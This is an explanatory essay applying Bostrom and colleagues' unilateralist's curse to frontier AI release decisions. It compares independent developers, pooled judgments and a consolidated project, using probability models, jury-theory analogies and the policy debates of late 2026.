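# Pooling many AI developers' risk judgments versus relying on one consolidated project's judgment

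## The decision, the estimates and the arrangements compared

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each company decides when to train a larger model and when to release one, and either step can affect people who have no dealings with the company. Before taking either step, a developer forms a risk judgment, which is an assessment of whether the step does more good than harm. Developers with good intentions and similar evidence can still reach different judgments.

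The effect of the disagreement depends on who may act. If any developer can take the step alone, the one that judges the risk lowest decides for everyone. If the developers first combine their judgments and then follow the result, one developer's error can offset another's, and the combined judgment will often be better than a single one. Officials, researchers and commentators have discussed merging the developers into one project. A merger would reduce the number of organisations that can act, and might also reduce the number that judge the risk.

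### Five developers and one release

Suppose five developers, A to E, have each trained a model of about the same ability. Each is considering whether to publish its model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run it. Publication could speed up medical research and help companies find flaws in their software. It could also help a small group build a biological weapon. Nobody can recall published copies, and once one developer has published, it makes little difference whether the other four do.

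Let V* stand for the true value of release, meaning its actual net benefit to everyone. V* is negative if the release is harmful, and no one knows it when deciding. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give a simple model of this situation. Each agent's estimate is the true value plus a random error:

estimate = V* + error

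Each agent goes ahead if and only if its own estimate is positive. The numbers are in units of one standard deviation of the errors, roughly the size of a typical error, because only their size relative to the spread of the errors matters.

A developer will approve a release with V* = −1 only if its error is larger than +1. If errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, this happens about 16 percent of the time. For a release with V* = −2, the figure is about 2 percent. In general, if F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, one developer approves a harmful step with probability 1 − F(−V*). Developers can also be too cautious, and will wrongly hold back a release worth +1 about 16 percent of the time.

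Bostrom and colleagues assume that the errors are independent of one another and symmetric, so that no agent leans toward optimism or pessimism. Error of this kind is noise. It differs from one assessor to another and averages out across many. But assessors can also err in the same direction. If all five developers rely on a test that fails to detect a dangerous ability, all five will think the model safer than it is. An error common to every assessor is a bias, and it adds a term to the model:

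estimate = V* + bias + noise

The following figures are invented, for a harmful release with V* = −1.

| Developer | Noise | Estimate with no bias | Estimate with a bias of +1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.7 | −1.7 | −0.1 |
| B | +0.2 | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| C | −0.3 | −1.3 | +0.3 |
| D | +1.4 | +0.4 | +2.0 |
| E | −0.5 | −1.5 | +0.1 |

With no bias, the average of the five estimates is −0.98, very near the true value, even though D has badly misjudged the release. With the bias, the average is +0.62 and four of the five developers favour going ahead. Asking more developers would not help if they used the same faulty test, but a single assessor with a different test might.

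Noise and bias are harder to separate in practice than the table suggests. If two of the five developers hire the same outside testers, those two may make similar errors while the other three err separately. The value of having five estimates depends on the correlation between their errors, which is the extent to which the errors move together.

The model also assumes that the step has the same value whoever takes it, which fits AI developers imperfectly. The assumption is reasonable for published weights, because the copies are the same whoever publishes them. It is less reasonable for a model that a company keeps on its own servers and rents out, because a careful company can watch for misuse and withdraw access.

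The other assumption is that every agent acts for the common good. Real developers have commercial reasons to go first, and much of the worry about having several developers is about those reasons rather than mistaken estimates. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a race among companies that wish, or claim to wish, to slow down but fear that rivals would overtake them. In the calibrated model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three racing labs get through the takeoff period, when AI capability grows rapidly, in 18 months, whereas a common rule for all the labs would extend it to 69 months. These numbers depend on the calibration, but the mechanism is simple. Each lab competes for a commercial prize, while a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have at stake.

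A race and a misjudgment can lead to the same early release, but they need different remedies. Removing the commercial prize would ease the pressure to hurry, but developer D would still believe that a harmful release was worth +0.4.

### Who estimates and who can act

The number of parties that estimate the risk can vary separately from the number that can release a model. The two are easy to confuse in the example because the same five organisations do the estimating and have the power to release. A government testing institute or a university group can estimate a model's risk without being able to release it, and a company that can release a model may adopt somebody else's estimate.

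Bostrom and colleagues give the deliberately odd example of a norm under which the tallest person able to act decides by her own estimate and everyone else holds back. Height is unrelated to optimism, so the norm removes the group's bias toward action. It doesn't otherwise improve the decision, because no one else's estimate can correct hers if she is wrong. A majority vote among the same people would also produce a single decision, but it would draw on everyone's judgment.

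This gives three arrangements to compare. The last column applies each of them to the five estimates without bias.

| Arrangement | Parties that estimate | Parties that can act | Outcome in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any developer may act | Five | Five | D releases the model |
| One decision binds all, after the five combine their estimates | Five | One, the group | No release: the vote is four to one against |
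| One party estimates and decides | One | One | No release if the party is A, B, C or E; release if it is D |

The first arrangement produces the unilateralist's curse, in which well-meaning agents take a harmful step too often because any one of them can take it alone. The second relies on pooling, or combining several estimates into one by a vote, mean, median or similar rule. In the third, the outcome depends on who is in charge. A single decider with the same spread of error as any one developer approves this release 16 percent of the time, which is much better than letting all five act alone but worse than a well-run vote among independent assessors.

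A merged organisation, however, might belong in either of the last two rows, depending on how it makes decisions. Its divisions could form separate estimates and put them to a vote, or its staff could prepare one assessment for one director to sign. Existing companies could also work either way, on a smaller scale. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic with the US president, who has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, because each is also one person making decisions that could eventually harm millions. Members of Congress have proposed requiring more than one person to agree to a first use of nuclear weapons.

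A vote among the five developers would count only the estimates of organisations that can release a frontier model. Bostrom and colleagues point out that such an electorate may lean toward action, because some parties that could have taken the step may have judged it a bad idea early on and never built the means. A laboratory that stayed out of frontier AI because of the danger would have no vote, though its judgment is as relevant as anyone's. The people who bear the consequences might also have a claim to a vote. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three agents able to act, two of whom favour going ahead, and millions of affected people who nearly all think the step harmful. They leave open how far to widen the vote. A merger would have the same gap, since at best it would combine only the judgments of the developers that merged.

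### What a consolidated project would be

A consolidated project is a single organisation, national or international, that replaces several competing frontier developers. Proposals for one differ mainly in who would take part.

The narrowest version is a national project. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a scenario in which the US government brings the development of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) into one project under its direct control. The government could do this without nationalising any company, because nobody else could carry out frontier training runs if its project took up the necessary computing hardware.

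Official US language has at times suggested a consolidated project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons, who recounts both remarks, thinks the nuclear framing has misdirected policy. It is unclear from either phrase whether private developers would have to stop their own work.

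Wider versions include other countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours a public-private partnership of the United States and its allies. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* examines a global project whose member states would keep restrictions on everyone else. A LawAI commentary sketches "OpenSeek", a joint US-Chinese laboratory that would take funding from both governments and build one base model with a separate version for each country.

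How much a consolidated project reduces the unilateralist's curse depends heavily on its scope. A US project would reduce five deciders to two or three, with governments behind them, and would leave developers elsewhere free to act on their own estimates. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if each country defers only to its own laws, the country that views an initiative most favourably is the most likely to allow it.

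Supporters of consolidation mostly argue that the merged developers, with no rival to overtake them, could put more of their resources into safety research. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* adds that the process could be more democratic. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a national project may also be the most secure option, because a state can impose strict standards on personnel, buildings and networks. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports severe weaknesses in American AI security, such as data-centre components from Chinese manufacturers. But it holds that the country must fix these whether or not it launches a national project, which weakens security as a reason for merging.

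Opponents worry most about power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* warns that a government could use a national project to undermine democracy at home, and that other states would see the project as a threat. A global project could also become powerful relative to any single member state, and setting it up would take perhaps unprecedented coordination. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, concludes with much uncertainty that centralising would probably do more harm than good.

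Most of these arguments concern speed, security and power. Few address whether one project would judge risks more or less accurately than several developers, though Forethought notes that a single project would leave fewer outsiders with the expertise to expose malpractice.

Public ownership is a separate issue, though the two are often debated together. Senator Bernie Sanders has argued that the government should own half of the large AI companies, and some senior Trump administration officials have reportedly held preliminary talks with developers about shares or profit-sharing. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer describes these plans and rejects them all, arguing that societies discover which ideas work through competition among firms. On the left, Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*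 (October 2026) calls for outright nationalisation. A government that owned half of each of five companies could leave all five in place as separate assessors, but it would gain a means of holding them to one decision.

Popular labels are also unreliable. "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory, suggests a merger of developers but often refers to something else. *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (Koukoulopoulos, 2026) uses the name in calling for an institutional response by scientists to AI's arrival in research, and *Il CERN dell'intelligenza artificiale non è un centro di ricerca* (Kettmaier, 2026) uses it for shared European infrastructure and the rules for governing it. The US government's Genesis Mission applies AI to 278 research projects with more than $5 billion of federal money, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI,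 Anthropic, Google and others are contributing to its consortium, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (FedScoop, 2026), but they remain separate companies and still make their own release decisions.

### The debate in late 2026

As of early December 2026, the leading developers had not merged, and policy had moved toward common limits on separate companies. In September, the leaders of all the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation. President Trump dismissed the calls (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*). On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. On November 20, a day after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump said they had agreed to "joint guardrails" for AI. China's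 record of the meeting adds little detail (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*).

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that is also a policy recommendation, presents the most developed alternative to consolidation. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, developers publish all their AI research, and dozens of companies reach the frontier while superintelligence is delayed until 2040. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise the plan, each country would regulate its own companies and everyone could verify what the others were doing. There would be no single global regulator. The plan would keep many assessors, give them far more shared evidence than they have now, and rely on the deal to stop any of them from acting alone.

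A merger would rely on there being nobody else to act, so whether it lifted the curse would depend on how many of the parties able to take the step were inside it. The quality of its decisions would depend on what it did with the estimates that A, B, C, D and E used to make separately. The project could keep collecting them and give them weight, or it could replace them with a single estimate that nobody can check.

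## When any one developer can act: the unilateralist's curse

In the example with five developers, D released a harmful model because D's error of +1.4 was larger than the harm of 1. The chance that at least one developer makes an error that large grows with the number of developers. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how fast it grows.

### The probability that someone goes ahead

One developer holds back from a harmful release with probability F(−V*), the chance that its error is no larger than the harm. If errors are independent, the probability that all N developers hold back is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. The release happens unless everyone holds back, so its probability is

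P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

For V* = −1 and normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, F(1) is about 0.841. A second developer therefore raises the probability of release from 15.9 percent to 29.2 percent. The table gives the probability of release for larger groups and for other degrees of harm.

| Developers able to act | V* = −0.5 | V* = −1 | V* = −2 | V* = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
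| 4 | 77.1% | 49.9% | 8.8% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 57.8% | 10.9% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 97.5% | 82.2% | 20.6% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 96.8% | 36.9% | 2.7% |

Bostrom and colleagues say that when V* = −1, the probability of release passes 50 percent at four agents. The exact figure for four is just under 50 percent, so release becomes more likely than not only with a fifth developer.

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, includes a short proof that P approaches 1 as N grows. F(−V*) is normally below 1, so F(−V*)^N shrinks towards 0 as N rises. The exception is when errors have an upper limit and the harm exceeds it, because then no well-meaning developer would approve the release, however many there were.

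The curse therefore matters mostly for steps whose harm is hard to see. With five developers, the expected loss (each harm multiplied by its probability) is greatest when V* is near −1, at about 0.58. It falls to about 0.22 at V* = −2, because few developers would misjudge a harm that large. This result assumes normally distributed errors, which are very rarely extreme. If developers sometimes make huge misjudgments, the figures in the right-hand columns of the table are too low.

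In this example, the table also shows that halving every developer's errors would reduce the probability of release more than merging five developers into one with the old evidence. Value is measured in units of a typical error, so halving the errors turns a harm of −1 into a harm of −2. With five developers, the probability of release would fall from 57.8 percent to 10.9 percent. Cutting the number of developers from five to one, with no improvement in evidence, would reduce it only to 15.9 percent.

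### Why good intentions do not prevent it

The curse resembles a known problem in auctions, the winner's curse. Suppose five firms bid for a stand of timber worth 100, and their estimates are right on average with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the five estimates will average about 111.6, and with twenty firms it will average about 118.7. If each firm bids its own estimate, the most optimistic firm wins and usually overpays. Experienced bidders allow for this by bidding less than their estimate.

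Bidders want a bargain for themselves, while the agents in Bostrom and colleagues' model want what is best for everyone, but the arithmetic is the same. The group acts too often even if no agent leans toward optimism, because the highest estimate determines whether it acts, and that estimate tends to be too high. Adding independent assessors brings the average estimate closer to the truth but pushes the highest one further from it, so one more developer can improve a pooled decision and worsen an unpooled one.

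Selfishness and optimism would add to the problem. In the notes to the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues observe that a self-interested agent can go wrong either because its interests differ from others' or because it overestimates its own gain. An optimistic agent may approve a very harmful step even when it is the only one able to act. Pessimism has the opposite effect, and the curse could sometimes offset it, though they think such cases may be rare.

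In their hydrogen bomb example, the people who revealed the secret believed they were acting for the public good. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and each had decided not to reveal it. Staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* thought this secrecy fuelled the Cold War and let a security elite set nuclear policy. They worked out the mechanism and published it in 1979 because they had concluded that the benefits outweighed the help it would give to countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publication was a mistake. Either way, the magazine's judgment overrode that of four governments, because the secret could last only as long as everyone able to reveal it chose not to.

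### When any one party can block a step

The same arithmetic applies when any one developer can block a release. Suppose a release worth +1 needs approval from all five developers. Each will wrongly object 15.9 percent of the time, so the chance that at least one objects is 57.8 percent. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as a form of the same curse. One of their examples is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes reflect national interests, but others may reflect a different estimate of the common good.

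Davis (2020), in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, applies the point to censorship. A reviewer who suppresses a forum post that every other reviewer thinks is fine is acting unilaterally, as is an author who publishes a post that other members think is harmful. Davis suspects that people sometimes invoke the curse to protect an interest group's power. One commenter on LessWrong, where Davis's piece appeared, replied that reviewers could take a vote.

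A consolidated project could create this problem internally. If five division heads each had a veto, the project would block most releases worth +1 and allow a release worth −1 only about once in 10,000 times. Some people would accept that trade for an irreversible step, but the project would still be strongly biased toward inaction, even if no division head were too cautious.

### How well the assumptions fit AI

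Three assumptions matter most when applying the formula to AI developers: the step has the same value whoever takes it, the developers' errors in judgment are independent, and one developer acting is enough to decide the outcome.

Many people in AI deny that the first assumption applies to their own side. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) criticises a plan that the blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep open. Safety-minded companies would build dangerously powerful AI before anyone else, spend their lead making it safe, and release it just before less careful rivals caught up. Buterin objects that this is in practice the same plan as the one held by people who openly want their own side to dominate. Both rest on the belief that powerful AI is dangerous and that the good side should therefore build it first.

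Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models this belief. Two developers compete for a prize that goes entirely to the winner, and a catastrophe would hurt both equally. If both are equally likely to deploy safely, the cost of a catastrophe has no effect on whether a developer would rather lead or follow, because it bears that cost either way. A developer that thinks itself safer than its rival has an extra reason to go first:

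saviour premium = cost of catastrophe × (own chance of deploying safely − rival's chance)

If a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, and a developer puts its own chance of deploying safely at 90 percent and its rival's at 80 percent, the premium is 10. Doubling the harm doubles the premium, so the developer that expects a catastrophe to do the most harm has the strongest reason to hurry.

Tan describes this result as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, but the mechanism is different. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, a developer goes ahead because it overestimates a value that is the same for everyone. In Tan's, a developer may recognise that deployment is harmful and still prefer to be the one that deploys. Pooling the developers' estimates of a common value would not settle this, because they disagree about each other. If each of two developers thinks it is the safer one,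 at most one of them is right. A merger would remove the premium between those two, but the merged project could still consider itself safer than a foreign rival.

Bostrom and colleagues also recount Joseph Rotblat's part in the history of the atomic bomb, which partly illustrates both mechanisms. In 1939 Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction, and decided to tell no one. After war broke out, he came to think that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat, so he had misjudged a rival as well as the weapon.

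The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful. If all five developers made the same error, they would all release the model or all hold back, and the probability of release would be 15.9 percent, as with one developer. Real groups probably fall somewhere between that figure and 57.8 percent. A single developer that judged the same release five times, with an independent error each time, would also have a 57.8 percent probability of releasing the model. Much of a developer's error presumably carries over from one review to the next, but a single project that keeps reconsidering a rejected release is still partly exposed to the curse.

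Whether a release can be undone depends on how the model is released. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut off access for everyone, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Axios also reported that open Chinese models were progressing rapidly, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which ranked alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on one leaderboard at the time. Z.ai could not withdraw an open model from people who already had copies.

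Bostrom and colleagues think the curse is milder, but still present, when others can reverse an action. Reversal costs money, some harm may occur before anyone notices, and parties that disagree may keep undoing each other's work. The formula therefore fits published weights best, because they can't be recalled. For a hosted model, it gives the chance that someone launches, which is higher than the chance of lasting harm.

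### Several projects as several chances of disaster

More developers can also mean more risk when nobody misjudges anything. Suppose five projects each train a powerful model, and each training run has an independent 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. The probability of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.95^5 = 22.6 percent

The two effects are easy to confuse because their formulas have the same form. The unilateralist's curse involves several estimates of one risk, but here each developer's training run carries a separate risk. The 5 percent is the chance that a run goes badly, not the chance that a developer misjudges it, and all five developers could correctly estimate that risk at exactly 5 percent.

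Pooling would not reduce the risk here, since the estimates are already correct, but making fewer attempts would. A merged project that trained one model instead of five would face a 5 percent risk, but if it trained five models with independent risks, the total would again be 22.6 percent. The number of developers matters only because it affects the number of attempts. If the danger lay in a method that all five developers used, either all five runs would go wrong or none would, and the total risk would stay near 5 percent.

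The benefits determine whether the higher total risk is worth accepting. Five projects that each cure a different disease might each justify a 5 percent risk. But if the first success brings nearly all the benefit, the other four projects add risk and very little benefit, and a merger that prevented them would be valuable even if the merged project's judgment were no better than anyone else's.

Theft creates a similar problem. If five companies hold models of similar ability, a thief needs to break into only one. A merger would leave one target, though thieves would probably concentrate their efforts on it.

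The introduction of rabbits to Australia, another of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, fits this pattern better than it fits the curse. In their account, many people could have introduced wild rabbits, and in 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin did. He reportedly expected that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

But many people had brought rabbits to Australia before Austin. Five rabbits arrived with the first British fleet in 1788, and KVIA, an American television station, reports at least 90 more imports over the next 70 years. Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022), in *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, compared genetic data from 187 rabbits. Of the 62 from mainland Australia, 57 belonged to one closely related group, which the researchers traced to Austin's shipment of 24 animals.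 The earlier rabbits were mostly domestic, and they either died out or stayed where they were. Austin's had wild ancestry, and within about 50 years their descendants had spread across an area 13 times the size of the species' native range in Spain and Portugal.

The outcome therefore depended on whose rabbits they were, contrary to the model's first assumption. Each importation was a separate chance of an invasion, and most did not cause one. The finding also makes Austin's judgment look less foolish. He could draw on 70 years of mostly harmless introductions, but they were poor evidence about a different kind of rabbit.

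### The principle of conformity and the historical record

Bostrom and colleagues propose a norm, the principle of conformity, as a general remedy for the curse. Anyone who is acting for the common good and could take or block a step alone should become less willing to do so, by enough that the group would act neither too often nor too rarely if everyone in that position did the same. People can follow the norm by sharing evidence before they judge, correcting their own estimates, or leaving the decision to a group or an institution. The last option, which Bostrom and colleagues summarize as "comply in action, defy in thought", doesn't require anyone to change their mind.

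Bostrom and colleagues also raise the main objection to their norm. They concede that it might not have made history go better, because much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals who defied their contemporaries. In 2013 they admitted that the norm seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and called this embarrassing. The 2016 version leaves Galileo out but discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably opposed leaking them, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the answer might change if outsiders also voted.

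They have two more general replies. First, the historical record may mislead, because people remember the lone actors who succeeded better than those who failed. The successes may have been more dramatic than the failures but less common. Second, the curse may have done good by offsetting another error. If scholars in past centuries deferred far too much to authority, a tendency to act alone would have brought them closer to the right balance. Science now rewards originality, so that offset may no longer be necessary.

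The second reply is a substantial concession. As the 2013 version explains, it implies that if people are still too deferential, lifting the curse without also correcting the deference could make matters worse. That version also suggests that past dissenters may have been lucky, since their many separate bets may have amounted to a single large bet on science that happened to pay off. If so, their success is no reason to reject the norm now.

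The model is consistent with free action having done more good than harm. When a step is worth +1, five developers acting separately will miss it only if all five wrongly judge it harmful, which happens about 0.01 percent of the time. A single decider will miss it 15.9 percent of the time. If steps worth +1 and steps worth −1 are equally common, the single decider still does better overall. If the good steps are more than about 2.6 times as common as the bad ones, letting anyone act does better. The historical objection may therefore come down to a belief that most contested steps were good. It is much less clear whether most contested releases of frontier models are good.

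A LessWrong post, *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good*, goes further than the authors' concession. It cites Harriet Tubman, who helped others escape from slavery, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. It argues that group loyalty and the punishment of dissenters still put strong pressure on people to conform, and that a general norm of conformity would add to this pressure. It also argues that in fields that need special caution, such as weapons technology, the dangers are already well known and altruists acting alone play a minor part. It recommends arguing from specific harms instead of appealing to a general norm.

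Some of these examples are not relevant to the model. Petrov helped prevent an action rather than taking one. Most of Tubman's opponents were not well-meaning people who had estimated the common good differently, and a comment on the post makes a similar point about Galileo and the Pentagon Papers. The claim about weapons conflicts with the case of *The Progressive*, whose staff published the workings of a hydrogen bomb for what they saw as the public good. The advice to discuss specific harms is sound, but it doesn't help much when informed people still disagree after discussing them.

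Other comments dispute whether the past is a guide at all. One argues that if the inventor of the machine gun had held back, someone else would have invented it slightly later, whereas some new technologies could do permanent damage the first time anyone uses them. Another responds that people in every age could have said this about their own inventions. A third warns that a group that discourages people from acting alone may also discourage them from thinking alone. Pooling would then suffer because the members' estimates would be less useful to one another.

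In 2013 Bostrom and colleagues also worried that the norm could strengthen groups that are already powerful. Their example is a cartel of mafia bosses, which is less dangerous to everyone else if each boss is willing to defy the others. AI companies that became used to deferring to one another about risk might also find it easier to cooperate against their customers or the public.

Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* and asks where it matters in practice. In many fields, institutions already catch individual mistakes. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on for further testing, because later stages exist to detect such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and says future AI fits all three. Estimates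 of rare disasters rely heavily on models rather than data, so they are likely to vary widely between assessors, which strengthens the curse.

AI in 2026 is a mixed case by Armstrong's test. The Commerce Department's action in June shows that a government can interrupt a hosted service, but the accord the developers signed in September is voluntary. The curse is a greater concern where no later check exists, as with published weights. Weights stay unpublished only if every developer able to publish them decides against it.

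## Whether developers hold back on their own

Developer D could correct for the curse without consulting anyone. One release is enough, so D's decision changes the outcome only if the other four developers hold back. If they do, they probably judged the release harmful. D should therefore value the release as if its own estimate of +0.4 were the highest of the five, in which case that estimate is probably too high.

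### How cautious each developer should be

Experienced bidders make the same adjustment to avoid the winner's curse. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious agents should be in a simple case, where the true values of possible steps and the errors in each agent's estimates both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. All agents use the same fixed threshold and act only if their estimate is above it. A lone agent should act on any positive estimate. The threshold that gives the best results on average is 0.54 for two agents and about 1 for four. Extending the calculation to five agents gives about 1.13.

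An agent whose estimate is exactly 0.54 has no reason to prefer acting or holding back. Half of the variation between estimates in this setting is error, so the agent should expect a true value of only +0.27. Its decision matters only if the other agent's estimate fell below the threshold, and taking that into account lowers the expected value to zero. With any lower estimate, acting would do harm on average.

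With a threshold of 1.13, D would not release its model. Five developers using that threshold would go ahead with a release worth −1 about 8 percent of the time, compared with 57.8 percent if each acted on any positive estimate. They would miss a release worth +1 about 5 percent of the time. Both error rates are below the 15.9 percent for a single developer, so in this example five cautious developers do better than one, even without communicating.

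The result depends on all five being cautious. If one still acts on any positive estimate, the probability of the harmful release rises from 8 to 21 percent, and if two do, to 33 percent. Developers also need to know how many others could act. If all five believed they had only one rival and used a threshold of 0.54, the probability would be 27 percent. The threshold also does little to protect against a shared bias. With the faulty test in the earlier example, D's estimate was +2.0, so D would still release the model.

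### What happens when everyone reasons this way

D's reasoning undermines itself if all five developers treat the others' restraint as a warning and so never release anything. Their restraint then stops being a warning, because they would have held back whatever their own estimates were. A developer with a favourable estimate would again have reason to act on it.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, study the same problem in a jury that can convict only if every member votes guilty. One juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others have voted guilty. A juror who privately thinks the defendant innocent may therefore decide that so many others are unlikely to be wrong, and vote guilty too. In their model, a unanimity rule can produce high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and the chance of convicting an innocent person can increase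 with the size of the jury. For developers, holding back corresponds to voting guilty, because a model stays unreleased only if every developer holds back.

Applying the jury model to a contested step requires a few assumptions. The step is equally likely to be good or harmful, and each agent has a private impression that is right 75 percent of the time. All agents want the right outcome and consider the two mistakes equally bad, so each favours the step if it judges it more likely to be good than harmful. They decide at the same time, so none sees what the others do.

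Suppose five agents each act whenever they have a favourable impression. The choice of an agent with a favourable impression then matters only if the other four have unfavourable ones. In that case the step has only a 3.6 percent chance of being good, so the agent should hold back. But if the others never act, their restraint carries no information, the chance is 75 percent, and the agent should go ahead. So neither everyone acting on favourable impressions nor everyone holding back is an equilibrium, meaning a situation in which no agent could improve the expected outcome by changing its own behaviour alone.

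There is an equilibrium between the two, in which each agent with a favourable impression acts with some probability x. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. The value of x must make the others' restraint just informative enough to leave a favourable agent undecided. If p is the accuracy of each impression and n the number of agents, the condition is

p(1 − px)^(n−1) = (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)x)^(n−1)

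The left bracket is the chance that another agent holds back if the step is good, and the right bracket is the same chance if the step is harmful. For 15 agents with 75 percent accuracy, x, the chance that an agent acts on a step it favours, is 14.5 percent. Each agent has a 25 percent chance of favouring a harmful step, and so a 3.6 percent chance of acting on it. The chance that at least one of the 15 acts on a harmful step is 42.6 percent.

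| How the agents decide | Harmful step goes ahead, 5 agents | Good step missed, 5 agents | Harmful step goes ahead, 15 agents | Good step missed, 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent decides for all | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Each acts on any favourable impression | 76.3% | 0.1% | 98.7% | below 0.1% |
| Each allows for being decisive | 43.3% | 14.4% | 42.6% | 17.7% |
| Majority vote | 10.4% | 10.4% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

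Adding agents no longer makes a harmful step almost certain, and the probability stays near 42 percent however large the group becomes. But 15 agents who reason perfectly and never communicate still get the outcome wrong 30 percent of the time, averaged over good and harmful steps, while any one of them deciding for everybody would be wrong 25 percent of the time. A majority vote does far better than either because it uses all 15 agents' impressions.

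This result is more pessimistic than the threshold result, in which five cautious developers did better than a single decider. The results differ because the agents have different information. In Bostrom and colleagues' threshold setting, estimates vary in strength, so an agent can wait for a strongly favourable one. In the jury setting, every favourable impression is equally strong, so an agent can act less often only by leaving the decision partly to chance. Risk judgments about AI come in degrees, so the threshold version fits them more closely.

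The relative harm of the two mistakes also matters a great deal. Suppose the 15 agents want to be 70 percent sure a step is good before it goes ahead, which makes sense when taking a harmful step is a little over twice as bad as missing a good one. Each agent who favours the step then acts only 3.5 percent of the time. A harmful step goes ahead about 12 percent of the time, but the group misses 67 percent of good ones.

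### Whether people reason this way

Experiments suggest that people can follow part of this logic. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) gave each member of small mock juries a private clue about the right verdict. Under a unanimity rule, many participants voted to convict even when their own clue pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. Group verdicts matched the theory less well.

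Oil companies have done better still. Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003), in *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, found that bids for US offshore drilling rights were largely consistent with firms understanding the winner's curse.

Both settings make it easier to judge how much to hold back than AI development does. An oil company bids many times, and whenever it wins and drills, it learns what the site was worth. A developer that holds back a release never finds out whether it would have been harmful, so it can learn little from experience about how cautious to be. The participants in the jury experiment also knew how many others were voting and how reliable the clues were, while developers can only guess at both.

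Bostrom and colleagues themselves conclude that the full calculation will often be infeasible. People are biased and have limited ability to calculate, and the value of a real initiative is seldom a single number that agents can adjust and compare.

They offer a simpler rule for agents who can't hold a vote, which is to imagine one. An agent goes ahead only if it thinks most of those able to take the step would favour it. The rule works well if agents predict one another's views accurately. It still helps somewhat if each agent overestimates how many others agree with it, as long as the most optimistic agents realise they are optimistic. D would need to recognise that +0.4 is an unusually high estimate, which it could learn from the other developers' published risk assessments without any formal agreement.

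Even a little communication can change the jury result. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997), a reply to an early version of Feddersen and Pesendorfer's argument, adds two features of real trials to the theory: a jury that cannot agree may cause a mistrial, and jurors can talk before they vote. With either addition, under some conditions jurors do best by voting their honest opinion, and requiring unanimity then leads to fewer errors than any other voting rule. The point about talking applies to AI better than the one about mistrials, because a developer who disagrees with the others can publish the model, while a dissenting juror can only force a new trial.

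Unlike the agents in the table, developers also see one another's decisions over time. If several companies have had comparable models for six months and none has published the weights, a company about to publish its own has a reason to reconsider. The delay is only weak evidence that the other companies think publishing is harmful, though, since they may be waiting because their models aren't finished or because they earn more by selling access to them.

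### When each developer wants to be first

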